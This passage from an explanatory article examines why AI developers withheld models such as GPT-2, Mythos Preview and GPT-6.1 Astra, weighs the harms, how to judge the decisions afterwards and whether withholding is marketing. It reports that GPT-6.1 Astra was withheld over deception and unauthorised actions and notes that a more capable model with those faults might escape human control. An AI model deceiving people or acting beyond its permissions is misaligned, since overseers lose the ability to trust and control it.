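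However, a discovery can be harder to protect than a model. A model's weights fill many large files and need expensive computers to run, while a few leaked pages might be enough to reveal a mathematical attack. Another model could also find the same weakness independently. The two companies acknowledged this by saying that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and they are adding safeguards to stop their own models from helping to develop new attacks. Secrecy gives people time to replace the vulnerable systems, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

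Outsiders also cannot judge the danger for themselves. Three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat on 2 December, but the National Security Agency on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic "apocalypse" was imminent. But bitcoin owners, for example, still do not know whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected. The Rupture Brief objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two companies and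 the officials they consult.

### The size of the harms

| What the company withheld | Main harm feared | Stated threshold | Who decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, spam and impersonation | None | OpenAI | Full release after nine months |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Severe and frequent cyberattacks | None in the announcement | Anthropic | Safeguarded public model after nine weeks |
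| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Severe cyberattacks | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI | Release with safeguards after four weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Deception and unauthorised actions | An unpublished "bar" | OpenAI | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after seven weeks |
| Cryptographic findings (December 2026) | Attacks on internet security | None | Both companies, in consultation with the US government | Still secret |

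None of the companies in these cases said it was acting to prevent human extinction. The GPT-6.1 Astra case comes closest, because a far more capable model with the same faults might escape human control, but OpenAI described failures on two tests, not a threat to humanity. The employees who spoke to Axios worried about something larger, but they were arguing about what their companies should do and had not made the decisions.

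No company cited a number of deaths or dollars when it withheld a model. OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6 Astra is indirectly linked to such a number, through the definition of severe harm in its policy. But the test that led to the delay measured what the model could do to computer systems, and OpenAI did not publicly estimate how many people would suffer as a result.

So AI developers already withhold models over harm from which humanity could easily recover, and in GPT-2's case over harm far below any threshold in current policies or laws. This is less surprising given that most of the restrictions lasted only weeks or months and left some people with access, so developers gave up much less than they would have under a permanent ban. A modest harm can justify a short delay, but it would take a much greater one to justify never releasing a model, which is what some of the employees wanted.

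### What happened after wider release

It is tempting to judge these decisions by whether the feared harm eventually appeared. How much this reveals depends on how common the harm should have been. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's fears are justified, and that if they are, people will visibly misuse the model within a year with a probability of 90%. If a year passes without any misuse, the chance that the fears were justified falls to

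0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If the developer feared a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening that year, an uneventful year lowers the probability that the developer was right only from 50% to 49.7%. A model with a real 1 in 100 chance of killing thousands of people would look harmless after release 99 times out of 100.

GPT-2 is closer to the first case. If it had been good enough to do much damage, spam and fake articles should have appeared quickly and often, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse suggests that OpenAI's fears about it were exaggerated. The evidence is imperfect, because machine-written text is hard to recognise and the first versions released were weaker than the one OpenAI held back. OpenAI was right about where the technology was going, since people later used much better models for spam and propaganda.

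The evidence on Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. In late August, more than two months after Fable 5 came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and over 100 other companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled attacks, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By their account, the worst had not yet happened. Anthropic may have overestimated the danger, or the precautions may have worked, since Fable 5 sends risky requests to a weaker model and defenders had been fixing flaws since April. It is hard to tell which, because nobody released an unrestricted Mythos Preview for comparison.

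The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so no later event can show what it would have done. It is fairer to judge each of these decisions by whether it was reasonable given what the company knew. Restricting Mythos Preview was clearly reasonable, because Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws that nobody had yet fixed. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was probably reasonable too, because OpenAI already had a better-behaved model on sale and its customers lost only the improvement from one version to the next.

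### Whether withholding is marketing

Critics have suspected since GPT-2 that companies withhold models to advertise them. Customers or investors who hear that a model is too powerful to sell may want the next one more. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that their businesses were growing while assuring governments that their models were safe. Restricted models can also earn money. Once participants in Project Glasswing used up their free credits, they would pay Anthropic $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced.

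Some of the danger was nevertheless easy to verify. Anthropic reported flaws to the maintainers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software, who fixed them. Publicity may have been a welcome side effect, or even part of the plan, but the flaws were real, and one had been in an operating system for 27 years.

The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than the last one, which would have been an odd way to advertise it. Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson accepted that executives' exaggerations have made AI seem more powerful, but thought many people in the industry sincerely believe it is dangerous.

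A company might withhold a harmless model for publicity or release a dangerous one for sales. Sales are usually worth much more than publicity, so a developer's financial interests should on balance make it withhold too little. The charge that companies withhold models as marketing is a reason to demand evidence when they claim a model is dangerous, but their claims of safety deserve at least as much suspicion.

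Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield made a different criticism in the Science Media Centre's collection: "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". On this view, voluntary restraint is harmful if it persuades governments that they need not regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic could weaken both objections by letting outsiders check their decisions. For example, an independent evaluator could run GPT-6.2 Astra and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra through the same two tests and publish both sets of scores.
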